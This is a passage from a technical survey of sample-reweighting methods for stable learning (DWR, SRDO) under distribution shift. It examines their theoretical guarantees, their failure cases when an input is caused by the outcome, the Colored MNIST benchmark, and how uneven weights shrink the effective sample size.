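so S₁ always gets a coefficient of zero, and so does S₂. No permitted weights can identify either input, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The proof chooses new distributions for the inputs but does not check that their means are zero. The result does hold for a regression with an intercept and weighted means that can vary. The coefficient of S₁ is then the weighted mean of S₂, so any weights that move this mean away from zero will reveal S₁.

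Xu and colleagues say that such failures are very rare. An exact zero is unusual, because a slight asymmetry in S would make the coefficient nonzero. With limited data, though, a coefficient near zero is as easy to miss as an exact zero, and many real features are roughly symmetric. Dropping a stable input is also a more serious mistake than keeping an unstable one, because a flexible model can learn to ignore the unstable input but cannot recover the information lost with the stable one.

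An analyst can reduce this risk by looking at more than the slope. Fröhlich and colleagues calculate the weighted average outcome at each value of a feature and prove that it is constant for any feature that does not affect the expected outcome. For Y = S², this average follows the curve, so S is easy to detect.

Weighting can even reveal a feature's effect that was hidden in the original data. In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 and are equal 80% of the time. The expected outcome is 0 when both are 0, 2 when both are 1, 5 when only X₁ is 1, and −3 when only X₂ is 1. In the unweighted data, the average outcome is 1 for both values of X₂, so X₂ seems irrelevant. Once the weights make the two features independent, the average is 2.5 when X₂ is 0 and −0.5 when X₂ is 1.

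As Fröhlich and colleagues point out, their measure still fails if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows 1, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome is 0.5 for either value of either coin, even though the two coins together determine the outcome.

A measure that Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed in 2021 would detect both coins. *Feature Importance* (2023) describes it as how much a variable would contribute to prediction if it were independent of all the others. The calculation compares the prediction error with and without the variable. Removing one of the two coins raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.25. However, the analyst has to estimate the full relation between inputs and outcome, including its curves and interactions, which the linear regression in stable learning was meant to avoid. If a variable is perfectly correlated with the others, *Feature Importance*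 treats its importance as impossible to estimate, for the same reason that the minimal stable variable set is no longer unique.

### Limited data and imperfect weights

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 assume unlimited data and perfect weights. Theorem 5.3 gives an upper bound on the error when neither is available. It compares the estimated coefficients with β_w, the coefficients that the ideal weights w would produce with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−t), the sum of the squared differences is at most

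noise + misspecification + weight error + terms that shrink faster than 1/n

where

- noise = 4·w_max·σ²·(d + 2√(td) + 2t) / (n·κ)
- misspecification = 8·w_max·B²·C²·(1 + ε)·(1 + √(8t))² / (n·κ²)
- weight error = 4·ε²·M / κ²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs, and w_max is the largest estimated weight; σ is the size of the random noise in the outcome, B is the length of the longest possible input vector, and C is the largest gap between the true average outcome and the ideal weighted regression; ε is the root mean squared error of the weights, and M is constant for any given ideal weights. A larger t makes the guarantee more certain but the bound looser.

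The quantity κ measures how far the weighted inputs are from collinearity:

κ = Λ − ε·√E[‖X‖⁴]

Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix under the ideal weights, and ‖X‖ is the length of the input vector. Errors in the weights can bring back some of the collinearity that the ideal weights remove, and the subtracted term is the largest amount by which these errors can reduce the smallest eigenvalue.

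Noise matters more when a few examples have large weights, because the regression then depends heavily on the random part of a few outcomes. The misspecification term also shrinks as n grows, unlike the bias in Shen and colleagues' bound, because Xu and colleagues compare the estimates with the best weighted line rather than the true linear part. A curve missing from the model can still shift the stable coefficients in β_w. In a small sample, it also makes the estimates vary depending on which parts of the curve the sample covers.

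More data does not reduce the weight-error term unless it also improves the weights. Yu and colleagues derive a similar bound for averaged weights, in which this term dominates once n is large.

Because the unstable inputs have coefficients of zero in β_w, the bound also limits the sum of their squared estimated coefficients. These will be small if the bound is small, but almost never exactly zero. The analyst therefore has to rank the inputs by the size of their coefficients and decide where to stop. (In their work on sparse variable independence, Yu and colleagues aim for the same minimal set and add a sparsity penalty.)

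The bound applies only if κ is positive, which is a strict condition. Suppose all d inputs have mean zero and variance 1 before and after weighting. Then Λ is 1 and √E[‖X‖⁴] is at least d, so ε must be below 1/d. With ten inputs and an average weight of 1, the root-mean-square error of the weights must be below 0.1.

DWR can miss this target even with unlimited data. In the example with Y = S + S², equal weights minimise DWR's loss, but their root mean square error relative to SRDO's weights is 0.71, and κ is positive only when this error is below 0.40.

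Theorem 5.3 does not address how much computation it takes to find good weights. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies the related task of removing spurious correlations using several labelled environments. It proves, under a computational hardness assumption, that efficient algorithms can achieve less than the data allow in the worst case. Recovery becomes possible when the environments differ in enough ways, and it takes less data the more they differ. Stable learning has only one environment, so it cannot use such differences.

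### Picking five inputs out of ten

Xu and colleagues tested the theory in a ten-input version of Kuang and colleagues' simulation, in which five of the inputs were stable. Neighbouring stable inputs had a correlation of about 0.24 before selection, and the simulation limited all inputs to between −2 and 2. The nonlinear term in the outcome was S₁S₂S₃/4 in one setting and the output of a small random neural network in the other.

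They selected examples using a stricter version of Kuang and colleagues' rule, applied to two unstable inputs, V₄ and V₅. At a bias rate of 2.5, an example in which both differed from f(S) by 0.2 had a 2.6% chance of being selected. The models trained on 10,000 examples at a single positive bias rate between 1.5 and 3. The ten test environments had bias rates of ±1.3, ±1.5, ±2, ±2.5 and ±3, so the correlation was reversed in half of them.

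DWR and SRDO ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their weighted regression coefficients. The researchers compared them with eight other ways to rank inputs:

- correlation or mutual information with the outcome, one input at a time
- the importance scores of random forests and two kinds of boosted trees
- the coefficients of ordinary least squares and the lasso
- stochastic gates, a neural network method that penalises the number of inputs in use

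For each method, they kept the top five inputs, trained a small neural network on them, and measured its error in the test environments.

This last step follows from the theory, because the proof that the minimal set allows the best predictions assumes a flexible model. The weighted linear regression can show which inputs matter, but it cannot represent the nonlinear term, so using it as the final predictor would leave errors that change with the distribution of the stable inputs. A flexible network trained only on those inputs can learn the nonlinear term and cannot use V₄ and V₅ as substitutes for it.

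Overall, DWR and SRDO identified the stable inputs better than the other methods in both settings. Networks trained on the inputs they selected had the lowest average error, and that error varied least between environments. Every method did worse as the bias rate rose. DWR failed mainly in the case mentioned earlier, where a random network generated the outcome and selection was strong.

Tree methods give high importance scores to inputs that help prediction in the training data, where V₄ or V₅ alone could replace much of the information in five stable inputs. Fröhlich and colleagues produced the same kind of mistake with a simpler outcome, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. They trained a random forest on 1,000 examples with five features. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. On average over 1,000 repetitions, the three irrelevant features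 scored higher than X₁ and X₂, because each was a reasonable proxy for both.

Xu and colleagues also varied how many of SRDO's top-ranked inputs they kept. SRDO ranked the five stable inputs first at all four bias rates they examined, for both kinds of outcome. The network's error across the test environments was lowest with exactly those five, because fewer inputs left out useful information and more let the network use unstable ones. In theory, extra inputs would not harm a perfect learner, so this result is the paper's best evidence for preferring the smallest set in practice.

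The test made selection easier in two ways. First, every method kept exactly five inputs, the correct number, which an analyst with real data would not know. Second, each stable input had a linear effect of its own, with a coefficient of at least 1/3 in absolute value. Because none of them acted only through a square or a product, the simulation did not test the gap in Theorem 5.2.

The sample was also too small for the theorem's guarantee in some of the configurations. The researchers tried capping SRDO's weights at 5, 10 or 20. With a cap of 10, Theorem 5.3 requires more than 12,000 examples for a guarantee with 85% confidence, even if the weights have no error. SRDO evidently works with less data than the theorem requires, at least when the stable inputs are only weakly correlated.

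In a later simulation by Yu and colleagues, stronger correlation among the stable inputs changed the ranking of the methods. They set the correlation between every pair of stable inputs to 0.9 before selection and generated the outcome entirely from a random neural network. With 25,000 examples and a bias rate of 2, the average error was 0.249 for an unweighted network, 0.231 for SRDO and 0.176 for stochastic gates. SRDO's weights also have to remove the correlations among the stable inputs, although Theorem 5.1 does not require this for V to drop out.

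## What the guarantee assumes and where it fails

The proof that unstable inputs get a coefficient of zero assumes that, in every environment, the average outcome depends only on the stable inputs. If the outcome influences one of the inputs, this assumption can fail, and no weights computed from the inputs will repair it.

### When an input is an effect of the outcome

Let Y be −1 or 1 with equal probability. S matches Y in 75% of cases, V matches Y in 90%, and S and V are independent given Y. V might be a code that hospital staff enter after a diagnosis, which another hospital could use quite differently.

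All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so the regression needs only their average products. These are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for S and Y, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for V and Y, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for S and V. The coefficients are

β_S = (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.214

β_V = (0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.714

S and V agree in 70% of cases. Weighting those cases by 5/7 and the rest by 5/3 makes S and V independent, but the regression coefficients stay the same. The average of Y is 0.929 when S and V are both 1, and −0.5 when S is 1 and V is −1. Reversing the signs of both S and V reverses the sign of the average. The formula 0.214·S + 0.714·V matches all four averages, so it remains the best fit under any weights that depend only on S and V.

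The sign of Y predicted from this line always matches the sign of V, because V has the larger coefficient. The prediction is right 90% of the time in training. If V agrees with Y only 10% of the time elsewhere, accuracy also falls to 10%, while a prediction from S alone is still right 75% of the time.

This is consistent with the theorem because V improves the prediction of Y even when S is known, so V belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the training data. Weights that also depended on Y could break the link between V and Y, but the analyst would have to know to target V, since treating S the same way would remove its useful signal.

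We cannot tell from the training data which kind of shift to expect. Suppose another process produces the same training data, but Y depends on S and V through a fixed rule, as covariate shift requires. In the new environment, S and V agree in only 30% of cases.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | V is an effect of Y and its agreement falls to 10% | Covariate shift: S and V agree in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
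| Regression on S and V | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| S alone | 75% | 75% | 46% |

Keeping V is a serious mistake in one new environment and clearly right in the other. Both environments have the same distribution of inputs, since S and V agree in 30% of cases in each. An analyst with plenty of unlabelled test data therefore could not choose between the predictors without knowing something about how the data arose.

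### Which prediction tasks are at risk

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) discusses this question in a dialogue between two fictional students. One recalls the view that the distribution of Y given X is often stable when X causes Y, and often changes when X is an effect of Y. The other argues that in most image classification the picture causes the label, because people look at the picture and then write the label. The relation is stable if annotators everywhere label pictures in nearly the same way. Predicting a tumour biopsy result from an X-ray is different, because nobody derives the biopsy result from the X-ray.

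A hidden common cause of V and Y can create the same problem. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares covariate shift with cases in which the outcome causes an input or a confounder affects both the input and the outcome. For the linear and polynomial models it studies, ordinary training stays biased in the last two cases even with infinite data. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment, can come close to the right predictor. But its guarantee requires many environments, on the order of 100 for a polynomial of degree 2 in ten inputs, while stable learning has only one.

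An input that is an effect of Y can still be stable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* suggests that when Y causes X, it is more sensible to assume that the distribution of X given Y stays fixed while the frequency of each outcome varies. In the example, using V as the prediction of Y would then remain 90% accurate however common each outcome became. The distribution of Y given the inputs would still change, so the analyst might need to adjust the predictions for the new frequencies.

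Kuang and colleagues simulate stable and unstable inputs that start out independent, stable inputs that cause unstable ones, and unstable inputs that cause stable ones. They do not test inputs that the outcome causes.

### How Colored MNIST ties color to the label

The best-known test of an input caused by the outcome is Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and creates each example as follows:

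1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Choose red or green to match the flipped label, then swap the color with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

Shape therefore matches the final label in 75% of cases, and color matches it in 80% or 90% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two binary features, giving it the same form as the example with S and V. The paper also examines versions in which color rather than the digit has the stable relation to the label.

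A network with ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network that saw only grayscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Invariant risk minimisation could use the difference in color's reliability between the two training environments, which is unavailable to a method that treats all the training data as one environment.

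The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. In the original version, color depends on the label after flipping, so it helps predict which labels were flipped, even when the digit is known. If color instead depends on the label before flipping, it gives no information about the flips. The distribution of the final label given shape and color then depends on shape alone, and changing the colors is a pure covariate shift. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) assigns color based on the label before flipping.

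As described, the test in Yu and colleagues' 2025 paper on averaging sample weights does the same, although they present it as following the original. The color swap has probability 0.25 in training and 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the test environments, and a quarter of the labels are flipped in all of them. With those numbers, changing the order of the color swap and the label flip gives quite a different problem.

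| | Color follows the flipped label | Color follows the label before flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Color matches the final label in training | 75% | 62.5% |
| Color matches it when the swap probability is 0.9 | 10% | 30% |
| Regression coefficients of shape and color | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Does the label depend on color once shape is known? | Yes | No |

Yu and colleagues found that averaging several sets of weights reduced the errors of existing reweighting methods in this test. Because they compared reweighting with and without averaging, the result mainly shows the benefit of less erratic weights. If the code follows the description, the test also satisfies the covariate shift assumption, so the gains are not evidence that weighting can handle an input caused by the outcome.

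The last column of the table is puzzling because a regression given the true shape would ignore color even without weights. But a real model receives pixels and has to recognise the shape itself. Suppose its internal shape detector is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else. A regression on the detector's output and the color then gives them coefficients of 0.25 and 0.18, because color helps correct the detector's mistakes. Weights that make the detector's output independent of color leave both coefficients unchanged, for the same reason as in the example with S and V. Kuang and colleagues' assumption that the data include every stable variable is therefore demanding, because measuring a stable variable with error can be enough to violate it.

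Ahuja and colleagues built new versions of Colored MNIST to separate these cases. When the link between color and label came from how the examples were selected, a form of covariate shift, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation performed similarly. In the original version and in two versions with confounding, ordinary training did poorly however much data it had, and invariant risk minimisation did much better.

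### Combinations that never occur in training

Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that every combination of possible input values has a positive density in training. They defend this by arguing that data always contain some uncertainty, but inputs that violate it are easy to find. If a table has one column for "lives in the north" and another for "lives in the south", no row has a 1 in both, and no weights can make the two columns independent while both still vary.

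In the simplest case, S and V are each −1 or 1 and always coincide. Let a be the share of the total weight on examples where both are 1. The weighted covariance of S and V is

4a(1 − a)

which is zero only if a is 0 or 1. All the weight is then on one combination, neither input varies, and the regression cannot estimate a slope for either.

If Y = S and V always equals S in training, any two coefficients on S and V that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't favor 1 and 0 over any other such pair. A small ridge penalty would make each about 0.5. In an environment where V = −S, coefficients of 1 and 0 would still predict perfectly, but 0.5 and 0.5 would always predict 0, and 0 and 1 would always give the wrong sign.

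DWR and SRDO respond differently to this situation. Suppose the two combinations are equally common and DWR's weights average 1, with a penalty of 0.1 times their mean square. The decorrelation loss is smallest when almost all the weight is on one combination, and minimizing the loss plus the penalty puts 99.4% of the weight there. DWR then nearly discards half the data without separating S from V.

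SRDO would leave the data unchanged. Each of the two observed combinations makes up half of the original rows and a quarter of the shuffled ones, so an accurate classifier gives every original row odds of 0.5. Dividing by the average turns all the weights into 1, which makes the inputs look as if they were already independent. An analyst can catch this by checking the average odds before dividing. With tables of equal size, the average should be about 1 if the original data cover every combination in the shuffled table. Here it is 0.5, because half of the shuffled rows have combinations that the original data lack.

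A rare combination still satisfies the assumption, but that may not help much in practice. If S and V differ in only 10 of 1,000 examples, the weights that make them independent put half of the total weight on those 10.

The test environment must also stay within the range of the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs unlike any in training. Knowing the relation's form can fill some gaps. For example, an analyst who knows the relation is linear can extend it beyond the observed range. But even a correct linear model cannot separate the effects of two features that always coincide.

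### When a flexible model needs no weights

Xu and colleagues' theory implies that under covariate shift, a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data needs no reweighting as long as every combination of inputs occurs in training. Ahuja and colleagues likewise prove that under covariate shift, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both approach predicting the average outcome given the inputs, and need similar amounts of data.

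Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting under covariate shift, which Xu and colleagues cite, showed that with unlimited data, equal weights are best if the model is correct, and the density ratio between the target population and the sample is best if it is not. The density-ratio weights adjust the sample to match a known target population rather than to make the features independent. Yu and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that stable learning has a bias to remove only when the model is misspecified to some degree.

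The three-valued example with Y = S + S² shows how little weighting may add. Suppose the outcome has random noise with variance 1, which adds 1 to every predictor's mean squared error; any error beyond that is excess error. A table of average outcomes for the six combinations of S and V can represent any relation between these inputs and the average outcome. With 1,000 training examples, its excess error from estimation is about 0.006 in the training environment and 0.013 after V's relation to S is swapped. After the swap, the excess error is about 0.457 for the linear regression on S and V and about 0.222 for the stable linear predictor S + 2/3. The table does far better than the stable predictor even though it makes full use of V. A table of averages for S alone would do slightly better still, with an excess error of 0.003 in both environments.

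Kuang and colleagues reply that analysts rarely know the true model. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* also describes unstable predictions under covariate shift as a problem especially for misspecified models. The reply is strongest when there are many inputs, because a table of averages would then need more entries than the data can support. The analyst therefore has to assume a simpler form, which will usually be wrong somewhere.

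A large neural network does not settle the matter either, because it may have far more parameters than training examples. Many different functions then fit the data, and the training procedure tends to choose a simple one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives an example with twice as many inputs as examples, in which the cause of Y needs enormous coefficients and an effect of Y needs only tiny ones. A method that prefers small coefficients will use the effect. (Networks that fit every training example perfectly create a further difficulty, because sample weights may then have little influence on them.)

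A misspecified model alone does not justify reweighting, because reweighting does not add the missing term. An analyst who suspects a nonlinear effect or an interaction should first check whether the data are sufficient to fit a model that includes it.

Stable learning is most useful when the data cover the combinations of feature values moderately well. If every combination is well covered, a flexible model can learn the full relation without reweighting. When some combinations are scarce, the flexible model does worse and reweighting can help more, but the weights become less even. It is hard to say in advance how wide the useful range of coverage is for a given data set.

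### Choosing the settings with only one environment

In their simulations, Kuang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose each of DWR's four settings from 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. A full search covers 625 combinations.

Ordinary cross-validation measures error on held-out data from the training environment, where using V improves predictions. Given enough data, it will therefore select the model without reweighting. In the three-valued example, it would select the regression on S and V over the stable predictor.

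Kuang and colleagues describe the practical problem as one facing a researcher with a single data set, but in the air-pollution test they chose the settings using outcomes from three states besides the training state. They also included those three states in the final results. The comparison with the lasso may still be fair if both methods were tuned with the same outcomes, but it is weaker evidence of how well DWR would work for someone with data from the training state alone. The six states not used for tuning are a better test of that.

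Shen and colleagues also used extra information in their photograph test, choosing the settings on a fourth context before testing on a fifth. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* was stricter and pooled the validation data for methods that do not receive environment labels.

The 2018 method for binary features stayed closest to the original problem because it created artificial validation environments by resampling the training data. An analyst could do something similar by fixing one set of independence weights and using them to score every candidate on held-out data. In the three-valued example, the regression on S and V then has an error of 0.296 and the stable predictor has an error of 0.222, which reverses their ranking. The scoring weights have to be the same for all candidates, because otherwise a setting could score well by giving little weight to the examples it predicts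 badly.

Artificial environments can test only the kinds of change that the analyst builds into them. When V is an effect of Y, resampling by the values of S and V does not change the average of Y for each combination of those values. The regression that gives V a coefficient of 0.714 would therefore have the lowest error in every artificial environment, but it might not in a real environment where V's relation to Y was reversed. The analyst could detect the problem with labelled data from even one other environment, if V's relation to Y differed there.

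## How reweighting shrinks the effective sample size

Uneven weights usually make the coefficients less precise, even when the weights are perfect. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision.

### From a weighted mean to a sample size

Take the weighted mean of n outcomes, Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Suppose the outcomes are independent and each has variance σ², whatever its weight. With the weights held fixed, example i adds wᵢ²σ² to the variance of the numerator, so

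Var(weighted mean) = σ² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

The plain mean of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) sets the two variances equal and solves for m, which gives

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this formula in 1965. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. In the three-valued example, where Y = S + S², the weights that make S and V independent have a mean square of 1.5, so 900 examples count as 600 and standard errors grow by 22%.

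If the weights average 1, their mean square cannot exceed the largest weight, so with a largest weight of 10 the effective sample size is at least a tenth of the actual sample size. The noise term in Xu and colleagues' error bound uses the largest weight, so it allows for more noise than a calculation from the effective sample size would.

Kish's formula only approximates the effective sample size. *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome, but in stable learning the weights depend on inputs that also predict the outcome. In the derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the variance depends on each squared weight multiplied by that example's squared distance from the mean, and the formula replaces the squared distance with its average. The effective sample size therefore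 shrinks more than the formula suggests if the heavily weighted examples are also far from the mean.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that the same weights can work well for one estimate and very badly for another. The difference is mild in the three-valued example. Counting only the noise in the outcome, 900 weighted examples have an effective sample size of 600 for estimating V's coefficient and 720 for estimating S's.

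Resampling the data in proportion to the weights does not avoid the loss of effective sample size. The resampled examples all have the same weight, so the formula returns n, but many of them are copies of one another.

### Less bias, more variance

Shen and colleagues combine the cost of weighting with its benefit. In large samples, their bound on the coefficient error is proportional to

δ/γ_w + (σ/γ_w) · √(mean squared weight / n)

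where δ is the largest modelling error, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ_w² is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. The square root equals 1/√n_eff.

The first term is the bias from misspecification and the second comes from noise. Removing collinearity raises γ_w, which helps reduce both terms, but it also raises the mean squared weight. Shen and colleagues expect the noise term to increase overall, so weighting reduces bias but increases variance, and in a small sample the added variance can outweigh the reduction in bias.

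In the three-valued example, reweighting removes the bias in V's coefficient but increases its variance. Least squares has a bias of 0.278 and a noise variance of 1.04σ²/n, while the weighted regression has no bias and a noise variance of 1.56σ²/n. Ignoring the extra variation from the missing curve, the weights reduce the expected squared error once n exceeds 6.75σ². With a noise standard deviation of 1, seven examples are enough. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes more than 675. An analyst with real data cannot do this calculation, because it requires knowing the bias.

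### Two correlated normal inputs

The cost rises steeply with correlation. Let two inputs be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ, which is positive. SRDO's ideal weight is q/p, where p is the training density and q the density of the shuffled rows. Its mean square in the training data is

E[w²] = ∫ (q/p)² · p = ∫ q²/p

The integral is easiest to calculate for the sum and the difference of the inputs, each divided by √2. These two quantities are independent in both distributions. Their variances are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ in training, and both are 1 in the target. The integral therefore splits into two factors, one for each direction. For a direction with training variance s, the factor is

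√(s/2π) · ∫ exp(−u²·(1 − 1/(2s))) du = s / √(2s − 1)

Setting s to 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ and multiplying the results gives

E[w²] = (1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.4, the mean squared weight is 0.84/0.6 = 1.4, so the effective sample size is 71% of the actual sample size. At 0.49, the mean squared weight is 3.8 and the effective sample size falls to 26%. At 0.5 and above, the mean squared weight is infinite.

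The difference between the inputs sets the limit. Each factor is finite only if s is above one half, meaning that the target variance is less than twice the training variance. When the correlation is 0.5 or more, examples with inputs that are far apart are so rare in training that their weights grow too fast for the mean squared weight to be finite.

Several correlated pairs of inputs shrink the effective sample size much more than one pair does, because the mean squared weights multiply when the pairs are independent of each other. If ten inputs form five such pairs, each with a correlation of 0.4, the mean squared weight is 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. This reduces the effective sample size to 19% of the actual one, even though most correlations among the inputs are zero.

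Reweighting makes the coefficient estimates noisier than these figures suggest, because the largest weights go to examples with extreme inputs, which also have the most influence on a slope. For a single pair of inputs with a correlation of 0.4, the noise variance of each slope is 2.64σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for an equally weighted sample with independent inputs. For a thousand examples, Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 714, but the effective sample size for estimating a slope is only 378.

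An infinite mean square is also easy to overlook, because the effective sample size calculated from real weights always lies between 1 and n. Elvira and colleagues call this failure to detect infinite variance a major defect. With normal inputs and a correlation ρ above 0.5, the calculated size grows roughly in proportion to n^(2 − 2ρ), so at a correlation of 0.75, four times as much data only about doubles it. An analyst can check for an infinite mean square by learning the weights on half the data and then on all of it. If the effective sample size keeps falling as a fraction of n as the data grow, the weights probably have no finite mean square.

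### Aiming for a narrower distribution

Independence does not require each input to keep its original spread. Suppose the target makes the two inputs independent and normal with a smaller variance v. The same calculation then gives

E[w²] = (1 − ρ²) / (v · √((2 − v)² − 4ρ²))

The mean square is finite whenever v is below 2(1 − ρ), so some value of v keeps it finite for any correlation below 1. It is smallest at v = (3 − √(1 + 8ρ²))/2.

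| Correlation | Share of sample left, original variance | Best target variance | Share of sample left, best variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 0.84 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 0.75 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 26% | 0.65 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.39 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.13 | 35% |

(The zeros are limits for unlimited data.)

Reweighting to a narrower target distribution loses information about the outer part of the data. At a correlation of 0.9, 95% of the weighted distribution of each input lies within 0.71 of its mean, compared with 1.96 in the training data. The regression then mostly describes the relation near the centre, and its predictions can be far off for the more extreme inputs that a new environment may contain.

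Slopes are also harder to estimate when the inputs vary less. In the last row of the table, the noise variance of each slope is 21.7σ²/n, about four times that of ordinary least squares on the same data.

Narrowing the target distribution does not solve the problem of many correlated pairs either. With five pairs of features, each correlated at 0.9, even the best target variance gives a mean squared weight of about 199. A thousand examples then have an effective sample size of about five, which is too small to estimate ten slopes.

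### Sample size in the SRDO simulation

Shen and colleagues used those five pairs to test SRDO. With 500 training examples and a correlation of 0.9, SRDO's total coefficient error was higher than that of least squares, 3.42 against 3.24, and their average prediction errors were nearly equal, at 1.385 and 1.382. With 2,000 examples, SRDO's average prediction error was 1.384, against 1.613 for least squares, and with 10,000 it was 1.269 against 1.574. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor result at 500 examples to variance that cancelled out the reduction in bias.

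SRDO helped even though the ideal weights have an infinite mean square here. The learned weights were probably much more even than the ideal ones and removed only part of the correlation. An imperfect classifier can therefore be an advantage, though the analyst does not control how much correlation it leaves.

### More features

Kuang and colleagues varied the number of features in their simulation while holding the training set at 2,000 examples and the bias rate at 1.5. Compared with least squares, DWR reduced the error in the unstable features' coefficients by 79% with ten features, 39% with twenty and 8% with forty. It reduced Stability_Error by 83%, 88% and 47%, respectively.

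DWR's advantage in average prediction error, however, grew from 0.010 with ten features to 0.043 with twenty, and was 0.042 with forty. The number of unstable features tied to the outcome also rose, from one to four, which gave least squares more sources of error.

With 40 features, DWR had to remove 780 pairwise covariances by adjusting 2,000 sample weights. Either the weights had to be very uneven or some correlation had to remain. DWR's error in the unstable coefficients was 0.606, close to the 0.661 for least squares, which suggests that much of the correlation remained.

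Sample size mattered less when there were few features and mild correlation. For ten features and a bias rate of 1.7, DWR's average error was 0.476 with 1,000 examples and 0.480 with 4,000.

### Strong correlation among the stable inputs

DWR does much worse when the stable inputs are strongly correlated with one another. In their 2022 paper on sparse variable independence, Yu and colleagues set these correlations to 0.9 before selection and found that the effective sample size of DWR's weights fell to as little as a tenth of n at smaller sample sizes. With 1,000 examples, the mean error across test environments was 0.586 for DWR, 0.601 for SRDO and 0.435 for least squares. With 2,000, the three methods were about equal, at 0.421, 0.433 and 0.428.

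The 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues repeats this comparison with a slightly lower bias rate of 2.1 and a larger share of unstable inputs tied to the outcome. It also includes a much larger sample.

| Training examples | Method | Mean error | Standard deviation across environments | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Least squares | 0.393 | 0.057 | 0.502 |
| 1,000 | DWR | 0.600 | 0.054 | 0.701 |
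| 1,000 | SRDO | 0.405 | 0.034 | 0.486 |
| 2,000 | Least squares | 0.388 | 0.048 | 0.469 |
| 2,000 | DWR | 0.464 | 0.038 | 0.537 |
| 2,000 | SRDO | 0.410 | 0.028 | 0.465 |
| 15,000 | Least squares | 0.382 | 0.045 | 0.461 |
| 15,000 | DWR | 0.391 | 0.038 | 0.441 |
| 15,000 | SRDO | 0.428 | 0.030 | 0.485 |

DWR had a higher mean error than least squares at all three sample sizes, although its errors varied less between environments. With 1,000 examples, this stability was of little use because DWR's largest error was 0.701, compared with 0.502 for least squares. DWR's largest error was the lower of the two only with 15,000 examples.

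SRDO's mean error rose slightly as the sample grew, which a shortage of data cannot explain. This may be because a classifier trained on more data comes closer to the ideal weights, which are also the most uneven.

The design of this test is hard on both methods. The environments differ in how the unstable inputs relate to the stable ones, while the correlation of 0.9 among the stable inputs comes from the same underlying distribution everywhere. Removing that correlation uses up much of the sample and brings little benefit. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the correlation within every pair changed between environments, so there was more to gain from removing it. (Later methods try to leave the correlations among stable inputs alone.)

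Weighting helped when least squares had a larger bias. In a second set of simulations, Yu and colleagues used correlations of 0.7 within both the stable and the unstable group. With 1,000 examples and the same bias rate, the mean error of least squares rose to 0.532, compared with 0.460 for SRDO and 0.519 for DWR. The standard deviation across environments was 0.158 for least squares, 0.072 for SRDO and 0.055 for DWR. But at a bias rate of 2.5, DWR's mean error was 0.861, far above least squares' 0.602, while SRDO's was 0.488.

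SRDO still needed a lot of data when a small neural network replaced the linear model. When a random network generated the outcome, SRDO had a higher mean error than an unweighted network with 15,000 examples (0.244 against 0.221) and with 20,000 (0.288 against 0.262). Its mean error was lower only with 25,000 examples.

### Weights with no upper limit

Most theory on importance weighting assumes either that the density ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly. Liu and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions. They first estimate a relative density ratio, which divides the target density by a mixture of the target and training densities. With an equal mixture, this ratio cannot exceed 2, and a true weight of 100 becomes 1.98. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. The cap rises with the sample size, so it cuts off less and less.

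The theory still limits how extreme the weights can be. The average of w^m must be finite for some m above 2, and the bound on the weight error shrinks with more data only if m is above 4. For two normal inputs with correlation ρ, the average of w^m is finite only if m is below 1/ρ, so the first condition fails at correlations of 0.5 or more and the second at 0.25 or more. The theorem covers only inputs with a bounded range, so the normal case only illustrates how demanding these conditions are.

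The method also needs a sample of inputs from a known target, normally the test environment. SRDO's shuffled rows could serve as that sample, but they reuse the training values, and the theorem assumes independent draws.

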